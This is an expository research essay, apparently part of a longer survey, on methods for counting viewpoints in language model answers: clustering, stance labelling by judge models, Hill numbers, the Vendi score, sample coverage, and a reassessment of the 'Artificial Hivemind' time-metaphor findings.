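HDBSCAN, an extension of DBSCAN, finds dense regions without fixing a single distance in advance. *Are Economists Open to AI?* (2026), which uses it to sort economics publications by topic, explains it in three steps. First, the algorithm measures how far each item is from, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour, a distance that is shorter in denser regions. It then replaces the distance between two items with the largest of that distance and the two items' neighbour distances, which pushes isolated items further away. Finally, it connects all the items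 by the shortest possible tree, removes links starting with the longest, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of cut-offs. It treats items outside any dense region as noise.

The main setting is the minimum group size. When Schaeffer and colleagues set it to 5, the median topic had 32.5 groups. At 15 it had 11.5, and at 50 it had 4. With a minimum of 15, a viewpoint that appears in only 10 of 750 answers cannot form its own group, so the algorithm either discards those answers as noise or adds them to another group.

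A mixture model treats the answers as random draws from several overlapping clouds. Schaeffer and colleagues used von Mises–Fisher clouds, which are roughly bell-shaped patches on the surface of a sphere, each with a centre, a tightness and a share of the answers. Extra clouds improve the fit even when they correspond to nothing meaningful, so the method charges a penalty for them. It picks the number of clouds with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

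BIC = *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

Here *n* is the number of answers, *k* is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and *L* measures how well the model fits the data. With 750 answers and embeddings of 128 numbers, each extra cloud normally adds 129 quantities: 127 for its centre, one for its tightness and one for its share. This raises the penalty by 129 × ln 750, or about 854, so another cloud is worthwhile only if it lowers the other term by more than that. The method can still find too many groups, for instance by covering one irregular group with several neat clouds.

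The spectral eigengap method starts from a network that links each answer to its nearest neighbours (20 in this study). It turns the network into a matrix and calculates the matrix's eigenvalues, which indicate how easily the network splits into separate pieces. A network in three separate pieces has exactly three eigenvalues of zero. If a few weak links join the pieces, the eigenvalues might instead be 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.41 and 0.45. The largest jump comes after the third, so the method reports three groups. If the eigenvalues rise smoothly, the number of groups is unclear.

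| Method | Input | What determines the number of groups | Groups per topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | Distances between embeddings | Dense regions above a minimum size | 6–17 |
| Mixture model | 128-number embeddings | Best fit after a penalty for extra groups | 22–41 |
| Spectral eigengap | Network of nearest neighbours | Largest jump between eigenvalues | 4–23 |

These ranges come from the same answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore relied on conclusions that all three methods supported, not on any exact count.

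A simpler approach is to set a limit on how different the answers in a group can be. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a study of public comments sent to the US government, repeatedly merged the two closest groups of argument labels until the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the closest remaining groups exceeded 0.4. This joined labels such as "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access". The number of groups was not set in advance but depended largely on this limit. Mistakes in the embeddings affect all these methods. The most serious for measuring viewpoints is placing opposite opinions close together.

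### Same words, opposite sides

Here are three invented answers about compulsory voting:

- **A:** "Voting should be compulsory, because a fine would bring more poor people to the polls."
- **B:** "Voting should not be compulsory, because a fine would hurt more poor people than it brings to the polls."
- **C:** "Oblige every citizen to cast a ballot, and low earners will turn out in greater numbers."

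A and B share 14 of A's 15 words but take opposite sides. A and C take the same side for essentially the same reason, though the only words they share are "a" and "to". A good method should group A with C and put B on its own.

| Method | Separates A from B? | Joins A and C? |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering embeddings | Often not | Uncertain |
| Mutual entailment of claims | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Labelling the theme only | No | Yes |
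| Labelling stance, then reason | Yes | Yes |

Measurements of real embeddings cast doubt on the top row. Wright and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added. Replacing "information" with "quantum", which makes a completely different claim, gave a similarity of 0.805. In a more extreme example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences about research grants, identical except for the words "very well", had a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Changing the clustering algorithm cannot help if the embeddings barely distinguish support from opposition.

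The entailment check should separate A from B, since "should be compulsory" contradicts "should not be compulsory". But it may also separate A from C, because A mentions a fine and C mentions only an obligation. A model that labels themes might instead group all three answers under "effects on the poor".

The example is unfair to embeddings because negating a sentence changes far fewer words than a natural paraphrase does. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) tested embeddings on examples in which every opposing pair has similar wording and every agreeing pair has different wording. It reports the chance that a random agreeing pair scores as more similar than a random opposing pair, where guessing would give 0.5. In 13 of 18 tests the result was exactly zero, so every opposing pair scored as more similar than every agreeing pair. Embeddings looked "worse than blind" because of how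 the examples were chosen. A fair test also needs opposing pairs with different wording and agreeing pairs with similar wording.

Embeddings of ordinary text can carry some information about opinion. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) used data from online deliberations in which people voted on one another's statements. Participants were more likely to approve of statements whose embeddings were closer to those of their own statements. But this doesn't show that the embeddings represent opinion itself, because the closeness could come from a shared topic or style that correlates with agreement.

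Better encoders may reduce the problem. *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* (Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2024) found that standard sentence encoders group texts well by topic but separate opposing views poorly, and proposed encoders that take stance into account. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) found that further training on contrasting examples improved an encoder's results on tests of negation without making it much worse at other tasks. A simpler remedy is to sort the answers by stance before clustering them, so that the algorithm only has to group the reasons within each side.

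### Labels from a language model

A language model can also read the answers and label each one by its content. Schaeffer and colleagues used this method on answers to a request for a metaphor about time, labelling each with what it compared time to. The researchers labelled 15 answers by hand, then the model Claude Fable 5 labelled the other 735 in 36 batches. It could add a label when no existing one fitted, but couldn't rename or merge labels along the way. Answers from different models alternated so that no single model's style would dominate the early labels.

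Forbidding mergers during the reading produces too many labels. The researchers then had the list checked for duplicates and merged those they found, for instance "scroll" into "book", which reduced 42 labels to 37. They kept "ocean" and "tide" separate, though someone else could reasonably have merged them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that there is no external standard for how fine the labels should be. The same problem arises with viewpoints. "Compulsory voting helps the poor" and "compulsory voting helps the young" could be two reasons, or one reason about equal representation.

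In this procedure, a mistake in an early batch can affect every later one. For a separate set of labels, the researchers gave the model 100 answers at once and asked for one core idea per answer. A mistake then affects only that set of 100, but the method works only for pools small enough to give a model all at once.

Instructions for a model that groups answers need to specify which differences to ignore. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical questions, used GPT-5-mini to group answers that shared the same core clinical idea, even if they differed in wording or detail. The paper acknowledges that several groupings may be valid. Its authors checked 50 of the groups by hand. Reading through finished groups works well for finding answers that don't belong but poorly for finding two groups that should have been one, because that requires comparing answers across groups.

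### From claims to viewpoints

Essays with the same viewpoint can cite different facts, so a model that gives more examples would score higher on a count of claims, even if it always reached the same conclusion for the same reason.

Opposing essays can also share claims. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of essays that took strong, opposite stances on the same debate. On average, 12.7% of the supporting points in a model's essay also appeared in the opposing model essay, about twice the 6.5% for essays by people. For example, both sides of the debate over compulsory voting might say that poor citizens vote less often, one to argue that the law should make them vote and the other to argue that fines would fall mainly on them.

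The grouping has to track each claim's role in the argument. Kim and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to extract one main argument and a separate list of supporting points from each essay. For debates with two clear sides, the model first wrote down what each side asserts, then placed each essay on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. A study of viewpoints can adapt this method by first coding each answer's stance, then grouping the main reasons within each stance.

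Coding stance requires clear rules. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scores answers from 0 to 10 and tells the judge model to consider only the position asserted in the current answer, not earlier parts of the conversation. On questions about historical crimes, an answer that clearly condemns the crimes still counts as a condemnation if it also mentions economic recovery. A similar rule would stop a judge from coding an essay for compulsory voting as neutral just because it concedes that fines are unpopular.

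The categories must also mean the same thing for every question. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) had a model rate open answers to controversial statements as affirming, ambivalent or denying. For statements about morally controversial actions, it counted practical help as affirming and refusal as denying. This is reasonable for studying behaviour, but a model may help with an action without arguing that it is right. A study of viewpoints should code an answer as for or against only if it asserts that position.

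Once the stances are fixed, the researcher has to decide when two reasons are the same. Kim and colleagues' judge chose among "equivalent", "strong overlap", "weak overlap" and "different". The judge chose "weak overlap" for the argument that a vegan diet is healthy for most people if they plan it well and the argument that biological differences make it unsuitable for some. Both support caution about recommending veganism to everyone, but their central claims differ.

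How similar two answers must be to count as the same viewpoint can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Kim and colleagues looked at supporting points in model-written essays that shared a main argument. Only 9.1% of the points were unique when strong overlap counted as a match, compared with 60.6% when only equivalent points counted. Neither figure is the true one, so a study should report results for both a strict and a loose definition of a match, and compare models under the same definition.

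After judging which pairs of answers give matching reasons, researchers usually link every matching pair and treat each connected set as a group. However, a chain of near matches can join answers whose reasons don't match directly. To prevent this, the researcher can write a short description of each group's reason and check every answer against it. Answers that don't fit should go to another group or start a new one.

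Some answers give several reasons of equal weight, so a single label would be arbitrary. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) describes each text by the share of its content in each group of ideas. An answer with three sentences about civic duty and one about representation would have shares of 75% and 25%. These shares include the secondary reason, but they don't record stance, which needs its own label. Two answers with the same shares could still take opposite sides. The method also leaves out ideas that fit no group, which may include the rarest ones.

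### Checking the judge by hand

Nearly all these procedures use one language model to judge the output of others, and the judge may share the habits the study is trying to measure. If models tend to treat two reasons as interchangeable, the judge may do the same and miss a distinction that people would notice. Schaeffer and colleagues say that using models to rate the similarity of model-written texts is circular. They cite evidence that judges prefer text resembling their own and that ratings change with the prompt and the judge.

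They consider naming what a text says safer than rating similarity, because a reader can check each label against the text. Choosing a judge that isn't one of the models tested also helps, but doesn't guarantee independence. Claude Fable 5 wrote none of the answers it labelled, but six of the fifteen models that wrote them came from the same company. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the judge and one of the essay writers were both Gemini models. Wright and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to split the answers, and it was also one of the 27 models they tested.

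Agreement between models is not enough to validate the labels, because two copies of one model could make the same mistake. Schaeffer and colleagues' checks do show that their labelling is consistent. Some identical answers in their pool fell into different batches, and the labels agreed for 116 of 118 pairs of these duplicates. Another copy of the labelling model, working without the label list, chose a main label that matched the original labels in all 100 answers it read, once the researchers had allowed for synonyms.

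A sample labelled by people tests whether the judge model draws distinctions where people do. In Kim and colleagues' study, two authors independently assigned one of four overlap labels to each of 100 pairs of main arguments. They chose the same label for 72% of the pairs, and for 90% when the labels were combined into "substantial overlap" and "little or none". The judge model agreed with one author on 69% of the original labels and with the other on 63%, and with each of them on 93% of the combined labels. The two-way distinction is thus much more reliable than the four-way one, for both people and the model.

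Low agreement between human raters also limits how much a validation score can show. In Wright and colleagues' study, the judge's cohesion ratings correlated at 0.68 with the final human labels, but the two people's original ratings correlated at only 0.44 with each other, and they needed a discussion and a third person to settle on the labels. Small samples also make scores imprecise. Kim and colleagues found 70% agreement between their stance labels and one author's reading of 20 essays, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%.

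People should label the sample without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model wrote each answer. Because most randomly chosen pairs are easy, the sample should include many hard cases, such as opposing answers with similar wording and answers on the same side with slightly different reasons. The researcher can then weight the results to match the full pool. The test should exclude examples used to write or improve the judge's instructions. Kim and colleagues replaced the real debates in their instructions with invented ones for this reason.

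Researchers can also use human labels to train a classifier to recognise when two responses are distinct. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one that Zhang and colleagues trained on answers written by people. On new pairs that people had labelled, it scored 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a classifier still needs testing on arguments about contested questions before it is used to count viewpoints, because a difference that matters in one kind of writing may be trivial in another.

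## Counting viewpoints when some are rare

After grouping the answers, a researcher has to decide how much a rare viewpoint should count. Suppose 80% of answers support compulsory voting because it makes representation more equal, 10% support it as a civic duty, and 10% oppose it in the name of personal liberty. The pool contains three viewpoints, but two people who each ask once will get the same one 66% of the time. A plain count of three therefore overstates the variety that users see. Two other common counts give 1.89 and 1.52.

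### One family of counts

All three figures are Hill numbers, a family of measures named after the ecologist Mark Hill. A Hill number is an average of the viewpoints' rarities, weighted by their shares. A viewpoint's rarity is 1 divided by its share, so the rarities here are 1.25, 10 and 10. If *n* viewpoints are equally common, each has a rarity of *n*, so any kind of average gives *n*. With unequal shares, the result depends on the kind of average.

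| Order | Average of the rarities | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arithmetic mean | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 | 3.00 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 1.25^0.8 × 10^0.1 × 10^0.1 | 1.89 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 1 ÷ (0.8/1.25 + 0.1/10 + 0.1/10) | 1.52 |

The arithmetic mean is always the plain count, because a share multiplied by its own rarity is 1. The geometric mean is the exponential of Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The harmonic mean is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, here 1/0.66. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) derives the whole family from such averages. In general, the Hill number of order *q* is

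*D* = (Σ *p*ᵢ^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*))

where *p*ᵢ is the share of viewpoint *i*. At order 0, every share that isn't zero becomes 1, so the sum counts the viewpoints. At order 2, the formula gives 1/Σ*p*ᵢ². It fails at exactly order 1, where it would require dividing by zero, but the values on either side close in on a limit. The example gives 1.96 at order 0.9 and 1.83 at order 1.1. Near order 1, the sum is approximately 1 + (*q* − 1) Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ. Taking its logarithm and dividing by 1 − *q* leaves −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, which is the Shannon entropy (0.639 here), and the exponential of 0.639 is 1.89.

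Higher orders give rare viewpoints less weight. At infinite order, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains, rare viewpoints have no weight, and the result is 1 divided by the largest share, or 1.25.

Political scientists use the order-2 number to describe party systems. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, applied it to Western Europe, using shares of votes or seats instead of shares of answers. A parliament split 80, 10 and 10 has 1.52 effective parties. Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, a guide to the measure, warns against reading it as the actual number of parties, since a value of 3.00 can come from three, four, eight or even 23 parties. Different numbers of viewpoints can also give the same value. Three equally common viewpoints score 3.00 at every order. Four viewpoints, one with half of the answers and the others with a sixth each,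 also score 3.00 at order 2, but they score 3.46 at order 1 and 4 at order 0.

The first section used a different measure, the chance that two random answers differ, which ecologists call the Gini–Simpson index (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²). It is easy to explain but hard to compare across pools. Ten equally common viewpoints score 0.90 and twenty score 0.95, so doubling the variety barely changes the index. Shannon entropy has a similar problem, since each doubling adds 0.69 regardless of the starting point. Effective numbers double when the variety doubles. Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024), in *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, call this the replication principle, which means that combining two equally diverse communities in equal parts doubles the score if they have no species in common.

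### Choosing an order

Order 0 suits an audit of omissions, where the researcher wants to know whether a view ever appears. It is also the easiest order to distort, because a view found in one answer out of 40,000 counts as much as a view found in half of them.

Order 2 is closer to what people see if they ask only once or twice, since 1 divided by the order-2 number is the chance that two answers give the same viewpoint. Order 1 lies between orders 0 and 2 and weights each viewpoint in proportion to its share. Wright and colleagues chose order 1 because it accounts for how common each claim is and lets them say that one model is twice as diverse as another.

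The order can determine which of two models looks more diverse. Suppose model A gives one viewpoint in 80% of its answers and each of four others in 5%, while model B divides its answers equally between two viewpoints.

| Order | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.54 | 2 |

Newman and Peres-Neto discuss the same problem in conservation, where a biologist with limited funds must choose between protecting a community with more species and one whose species are more evenly balanced. They treat this choice as partly a matter of values. Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) likewise say that researchers have to choose how sensitive their measure is to rare and common species. Someone worried about minority opinions disappearing has reason to prefer model A, while someone worried about one opinion dominating has reason to prefer model B.

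A study can report all three orders with little extra work, since they use the same shares. It should at least name the order it used. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found more than 40 diversity measures under more than 60 names in 167 papers, so the word "diversity" alone doesn't identify the calculation.

### When viewpoints resemble each other

Hill numbers treat all groups as equally different. Two reasons for compulsory voting therefore add as much diversity as one reason for it and one against. Rao's quadratic entropy, named after the statistician C. R. Rao, takes account of how far apart the groups are:

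*Q* = Σ *d*ᵢⱼ *p*ᵢ *p*ⱼ

Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between viewpoints *i* and *j*, and the sum covers every ordered pair. *Q* is the average distance between two answers drawn at random. If all different viewpoints are 1 apart, *Q* reduces to the Gini–Simpson index, as *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions* (2024) notes. For the 80–10–10 pool, that gives 0.34. If the researcher treats two reasons on the same side as half as far apart as two on opposite sides, *Q* falls to 0.26.

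*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) introduced a measure of the same name that turns similarities into an effective number without requiring the answers to be grouped. The researcher first scores the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for completely different ones. The researcher then arranges the scores in a square table, divides them by the number of answers, and calculates the table's eigenvalues. The similarity function must be one that never produces negative eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues also add up to 1, they can be treated as shares, and the Vendi Score is the exponential of their Shannon entropy.

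If the answers within each group are identical and the groups are completely different from one another, the eigenvalues equal the groups' shares, so the 80–10–10 pool again scores 1.89. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023) proved this result in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* and extended the score to every order. They found that the order-1 version can miss rare groups. In one example, it stayed near 3 when a fourth, rare kind of object was present. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generated images.

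For two equally common answers with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The Vendi Score is 2 if *s* is 0 and 1 if *s* is 1. Wright and colleagues' embeddings gave a similarity of 0.94 between a sentence about Claude Shannon and its negation. If these were the two answers, the eigenvalues would be 0.97 and 0.03, and the Vendi Score would be 1.14, so the contradictory answer would add only about 0.14 to the count of viewpoints.

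The choice of similarity measure can reverse which of two pools of answers ranks as more diverse. Suppose that in a one-sided pool, half of the answers support compulsory voting because it would bring poor people to the polls, and half support it as a civic duty. In a two-sided pool, half give the same argument about poor people, and half oppose the law because fines would hurt the poor. A measure based on stance and reason might give the two kinds of answer a similarity of 0.5 in the one-sided pool and 0 in the two-sided pool, so the two-sided pool would rank as more diverse. A measure based on wording might give 0.4 and 0.9, so the one-sided pool would rank as more diverse.

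| Basis of similarity | Rao, one-sided | Rao, two-sided | Vendi, one-sided | Vendi, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate viewpoints, all equally different | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stance and reason | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| Wording | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.84 | 1.22 |

Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of similarity function as an advantage, since the same formula works for molecules, images and text. For contested questions, this freedom makes a Vendi Score hard to interpret unless the study explains what counted as similar.

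Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each series of collections, they varied only one property: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across topics, or how closely related the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Graph Entropy, based on a network of the embeddings, did best at 0.88. The average distance between pairs, a popular measure, did worse than both, and the researchers advise against using it. Some results changed with the embedding model. The test only varied topics, so a good result doesn't show that a measure can tell arguments for a proposition from arguments against it.

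When viewpoints already have reliable labels, Hill numbers are the safer main result to report. A researcher who also wants to account for how similar the viewpoints are can set the distances between them by hand and publish those distances.

### How many answers are enough

All these calculations use observed shares, but a sample may miss rare viewpoints. A viewpoint that makes up 10% of a model's answers has a 65% chance of appearing at least once in ten runs and a 96% chance in thirty. A viewpoint that makes up 1% has a 26% chance of appearing in thirty runs, and it takes about 300 runs to raise that chance to 95%. Ten answers drawn from the 80–10–10 pool will contain 2.3 of the three viewpoints on average.

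Gotelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary woods, each with 20 species of tree. In one wood, all the species are equally common, and two random samples of 20 trees contained 15 and 13 species. In the other, one species makes up 81% of the trees, and the samples contained three and four species, so each missed at least 16. Missing species affects order 0 most. Order 2 depends mainly on the common species, which even a modest sample will include.

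To judge how complete a sample is, ecologists estimate its coverage. For a language model, this is the share of everything it would produce, if it kept answering, that belongs to groups already in the sample. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the idea while breaking codes in the Second World War. The common groups say almost nothing about what is missing, because any sample would contain them. The useful information is in the groups that appear only once or twice. Wright and colleagues used this estimate:

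Coverage = 1 − (*f*₁/*n*) × [(*n* − 1)*f*₁ ÷ ((*n* − 1)*f*₁ + 2*f*₂)]

Here *n* is the number of claims, *f*₁ is the number of groups seen exactly once, and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a sample has 100 claims, with ten groups seen once and five seen twice. Then *f*₁/*n* is 0.1 and the expression in square brackets is 990/1,000, or 0.99. Coverage is 1 − 0.099 = 0.901, so the next claim has roughly a one in ten chance of belonging to a group not yet seen.

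The same counts give a rough minimum for the number of groups still unseen. The Chao1 estimator, which Gotelli and colleagues also describe, estimates this minimum as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), which is ten in this example.

Grouping errors affect these estimates because a claim mistakenly left ungrouped is counted as rare. If five of the ten single claims belong to larger groups, coverage is 0.951, and the minimum number of unseen groups falls to 2.5. Claims also don't occur independently. The answers Wright and colleagues studied contained about 41 claims each, and claims that support the same argument tend to appear together. Gotelli and colleagues warn that such clumping can inflate estimates of the number of species, and recommend recording only whether each species occurs in each patch of ground. A study of model answers could likewise record only whether each claim occurs in each answer. Assigning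 one viewpoint per answer largely avoids the problem, although answers to identically worded questions may still cluster.

### Comparing samples of equal coverage

Asking every model the same number of times favours narrow models. Suppose model A has five viewpoints and model B has twenty, with each model's viewpoints equally common, so B is four times as diverse. Twenty answers from each will contain on average 4.9 of A's viewpoints and 12.8 of B's, which makes B look only 2.6 times as diverse. The average coverage is 99% for A and 64% for B.

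The remedy is to discard answers from A at random until its coverage matches B's. On average, five answers from A have a coverage of 67% and contain 3.4 viewpoints. B now looks 3.8 times as diverse as A, which is close to the true ratio. The estimate is this close because each model's viewpoints are equally common. Roswell and colleagues report that comparisons at equal coverage are more robust than those at equal effort.

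Wright and colleagues calculated the coverage of every sample on a topic, then cut the model samples down to the lowest coverage that any model reached. A study can therefore lose much of its data because one model has low coverage, and at very low coverage all models will look alike. When coverage is low, collecting more answers from the broadest models is better than discarding most of the answers from the others.

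### Separating the models

A researcher can also use Hill numbers to split pooled diversity into a within-model part and a between-model part. The first section did this by subtraction, using the chance that two answers differ. With effective numbers, the researcher instead divides the pooled number by the within-model number. The result is the effective number of completely different models, which is 1 if all the models give the same mix of answers and equals the number of models if no two share a viewpoint.

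The order-1 results below are for the three invented pairs of models from the first section. In the split pair, the models always give opposite answers. In the mixed pair, each model gives both answers equally often. In the third pair, one model answers "for" 80% of the time and the other does so 20% of the time.

| | Split pair | Mixed pair | 80/20 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled diversity | 2 | 2 | 2 |
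| Within-model diversity | 1 | 2 | 1.65 |
| Between-model diversity | 2 | 1 | 1.21 |

Two models that always answer "for", one citing representation and the other civic duty, have a between-model diversity of 1 for stances and 2 for viewpoints. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the claim that models form a hivemind requires diversity to be low both within each model and between models.

The between-model number can only be compared across studies with the same number of models. A value of 2 means complete disagreement between two models, but a lot of overlap among twenty. Gotelli and colleagues give several ways to rescale it. The simplest is to subtract 1 and divide the result by one less than the number of models, which gives a scale from 0 to 1. The 80/20 pair then scores 0.21.

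Pooled diversity also depends on the weight given to each model. If 88% of people use one model of the split pair and 12% use the other, as in the first section's example, the pooled diversity of the answers people receive is 1.44 instead of 2. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) applies the same order-1 formula to the models themselves, so its "epistemic diversity" is the effective number of models in use, not the diversity of claims.

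A pool of models can be less diverse than its most diverse member. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) measured the variety of grammatical constructions in news text. The largest Llama model's text had an entropy of 3.284, while the text of all the models combined had an entropy of 3.265. Pooling added a few rare constructions that only one model used, but it also increased the share of the common ones that all the models used. The same could happen with viewpoints if one model expresses a wide range and the others mostly repeat its most common argument.

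Between-model diversity can also take similarity into account. Nguyen and Dieng (2025), in *Vendi Information Gain*, use the logarithm of the Vendi Score as the entropy and subtract the average entropy within groups from the entropy of the whole pool. If embeddings gave the split pair's opposing answers a similarity of 0.94, the pair's between-model diversity would drop from 2 to 1.14, making two models that contradict each other every time look almost identical.

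### Diversity across 27 models

In the largest use of these methods so far, Wright and colleagues applied order-1 Hill numbers to 70 million claims from 27 models. Their scores count claims rather than stances on contested questions, and the 155 topics include Diego Maradona, K-pop and the Berlin Wall as well as affirmative action and nuclear weapons.

Diversity rose over successive generations of Llama, Gemma and OpenAI models, but not of Qwen models. The largest single gains came with Gemma 3 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o. When the researchers compared the models by the average similarity between embeddings of whole answers instead, most of the improvement over time disappeared, as did the differences by model size.

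Larger models produced less diverse claims. Medium-sized models scored an estimated 910 effective claims per topic, while small models scored about 219 more than that and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same material. Errors could also explain part of the difference, because small models may get more facts wrong and every new false claim adds to the score. Wright and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and they say that diversity should be considered together with factuality and relevance.

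This makes a high score harder to interpret for facts than for opinions. *More Is Not More* draws a similar contrast for the entropy of a model's answers. High entropy is a sign of uncertainty when a question has one correct answer, but it reflects the range of reasonable positions when a question has several.

Retrieval, in which a program finds relevant web pages and adds passages from them to the prompt, raised the estimated average from about 940 effective claims to about 1,596. The top 40 Google results for each topic averaged 3,110 effective claims, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. The real gap is probably wider because the search sample usually had lower coverage than the model samples.

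However, the comparison is between one model's answers (within-model diversity) and web pages by many authors (pooled diversity). That is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to read several web pages or keep asking one chatbot, but it doesn't show that models as a group make a narrower range of claims than the web does.

Retrieval helped some countries' topics more than others, and the gain was larger where the search results were more diverse, with a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and the general topics. Wright and colleagues ran the searches from the United States, which may have limited what they found about other places. They also recalculated the scores without retrieval, using only claims that matched Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the models' claims about local topics reflected the English edition significantly more than the local-language one. The reverse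 was not true for any of the eight.

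## What similar wording does and does not show

Averaging the similarity between answers' embeddings is much quicker than extracting and grouping claims. *Artificial Hivemind* used this method to produce the best-known evidence that language models all write the same things. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced one of the paper's main measurements but disputed what it means. Both papers deal with creative writing more than politics, but anyone who uses embeddings to study contested questions faces the same problems.

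### The evidence for a hivemind

Jiang and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They kept harmless English requests of 15 to 200 characters, which left 37,426, and had a language model pick out those that could have several good answers. This gave 26,070 requests, such as "Write a metaphor involving time" and "Name one meaning of life". People checked a sample of 100 requests, and for 89 of them, most of the checkers agreed that the request was open-ended.

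For the main experiment, each model answered 100 of these requests 50 times each at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of answers that a model gave to the same request. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

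Similarity hardly depended on how much freedom a request allowed. The people who checked the sample also estimated how many reasonable answers each request could have. Where at least one of them said more than 20, the average similarity across 42 models was 0.800. For the other requests it was 0.837. The models may have ignored the extra freedom, or the score may respond only weakly to the range of ideas. (The estimates were rough, since different people judged the same request to have fewer than three reasonable answers and more than 20.)

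The paper's most striking example was a plot of 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models. In the original version, Jiang and colleagues wrote that "the responses form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

### One dominant metaphor and many rare ones

Schaeffer and colleagues collected new metaphors from 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three clustering methods found more than two groups on every topic, with counts from 4 to 41. They argue that the original plot hid most of this structure because it reduced each embedding to two dimensions. Such a plot kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new answers, so groups that were far apart in the full embeddings could overlap in the plot.

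The group counts are weaker evidence than they look. Schaeffer and colleagues ran the same methods on answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 models, none of them in the new pool. They used samples of 750 answers, the size of the new pool. The mixture model gave 16 to 18 groups, but HDBSCAN gave two or three and the eigengap method one to three. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the low counts to embeddings that lie closer together, which makes neighbouring groups merge. That may well be right, but a researcher who had used only HDBSCAN and the eigengap method could have concluded that the original description was roughly correct.

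Labeling each answer by what it compares time to gives a clearer result. The table shows these labels for the new answers to "Write a metaphor about time".

| Time is compared to | Share of all 750 answers | Share of the 617 answers with one metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 85.1% |
| A sculptor | 18.4% | 3.6% |
| A pickpocket | 16.4% | 5.2% |
| A weaver | 13.6% | 3.9% |
| Fire | 6.0% | 0% |

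The first column adds up to more than 100% because 132 answers gave several metaphors instead of one. These lists greatly affect the effective number. Schaeffer and colleagues report the order-1 values below, and the order-2 values are calculated from their counts.

| | All metaphors, including lists | Answers with one metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 (plain count) | 37 | 11 |
| Order 1 | 6.23 | 1.86 |
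| Order 2 | 3.6 | 1.37 |

The lists make up 18% of the answers but contain half of the metaphors (612 of 1,229). Only five of the 15 models wrote lists, and three Gemini models did so more than 80% of the time. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, one model's 50 brainstorming lists had an even larger effect, raising the effective number for all 43 models from 2.05 to 7.11.

Both effective numbers are useful. Someone who receives a list sees several metaphors, so 6.23 describes the range of comparisons on offer. Someone who asks for one metaphor and gets one will usually get a river. Two single-metaphor answers chosen at random make the same comparison 73% of the time.

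The answers can therefore form dozens of groups even if one metaphor dominates. Most of the groups may be small, and clustering can also split up the river answers because they make different points about time, such as that it never stops or that no moment can be kept. The labels distinguish 49 such points among the river answers, with an effective number of about 15. A researcher who compared the images could truthfully describe the pool as highly repetitive, while one who compared what writers did with the images could describe it as quite varied.

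The original paper was right that the answers were concentrated, but the weaver was probably not a second main cluster. Of the answers from the 43 models, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. The 43 models are not the 25 in the original plot, so the critics have not labelled the plotted answers.

Time was also an unusually repetitive topic. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the main idea of each answer in samples of 100 answers on each of twelve topics. The most common idea accounted for 68% of the answers about time and 23% of those about nature, and the effective number of ideas was 1.63 for time and 4.90 for nature. The river metaphor is ancient, so people might use it often too.

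### Comparing answers to the same prompt

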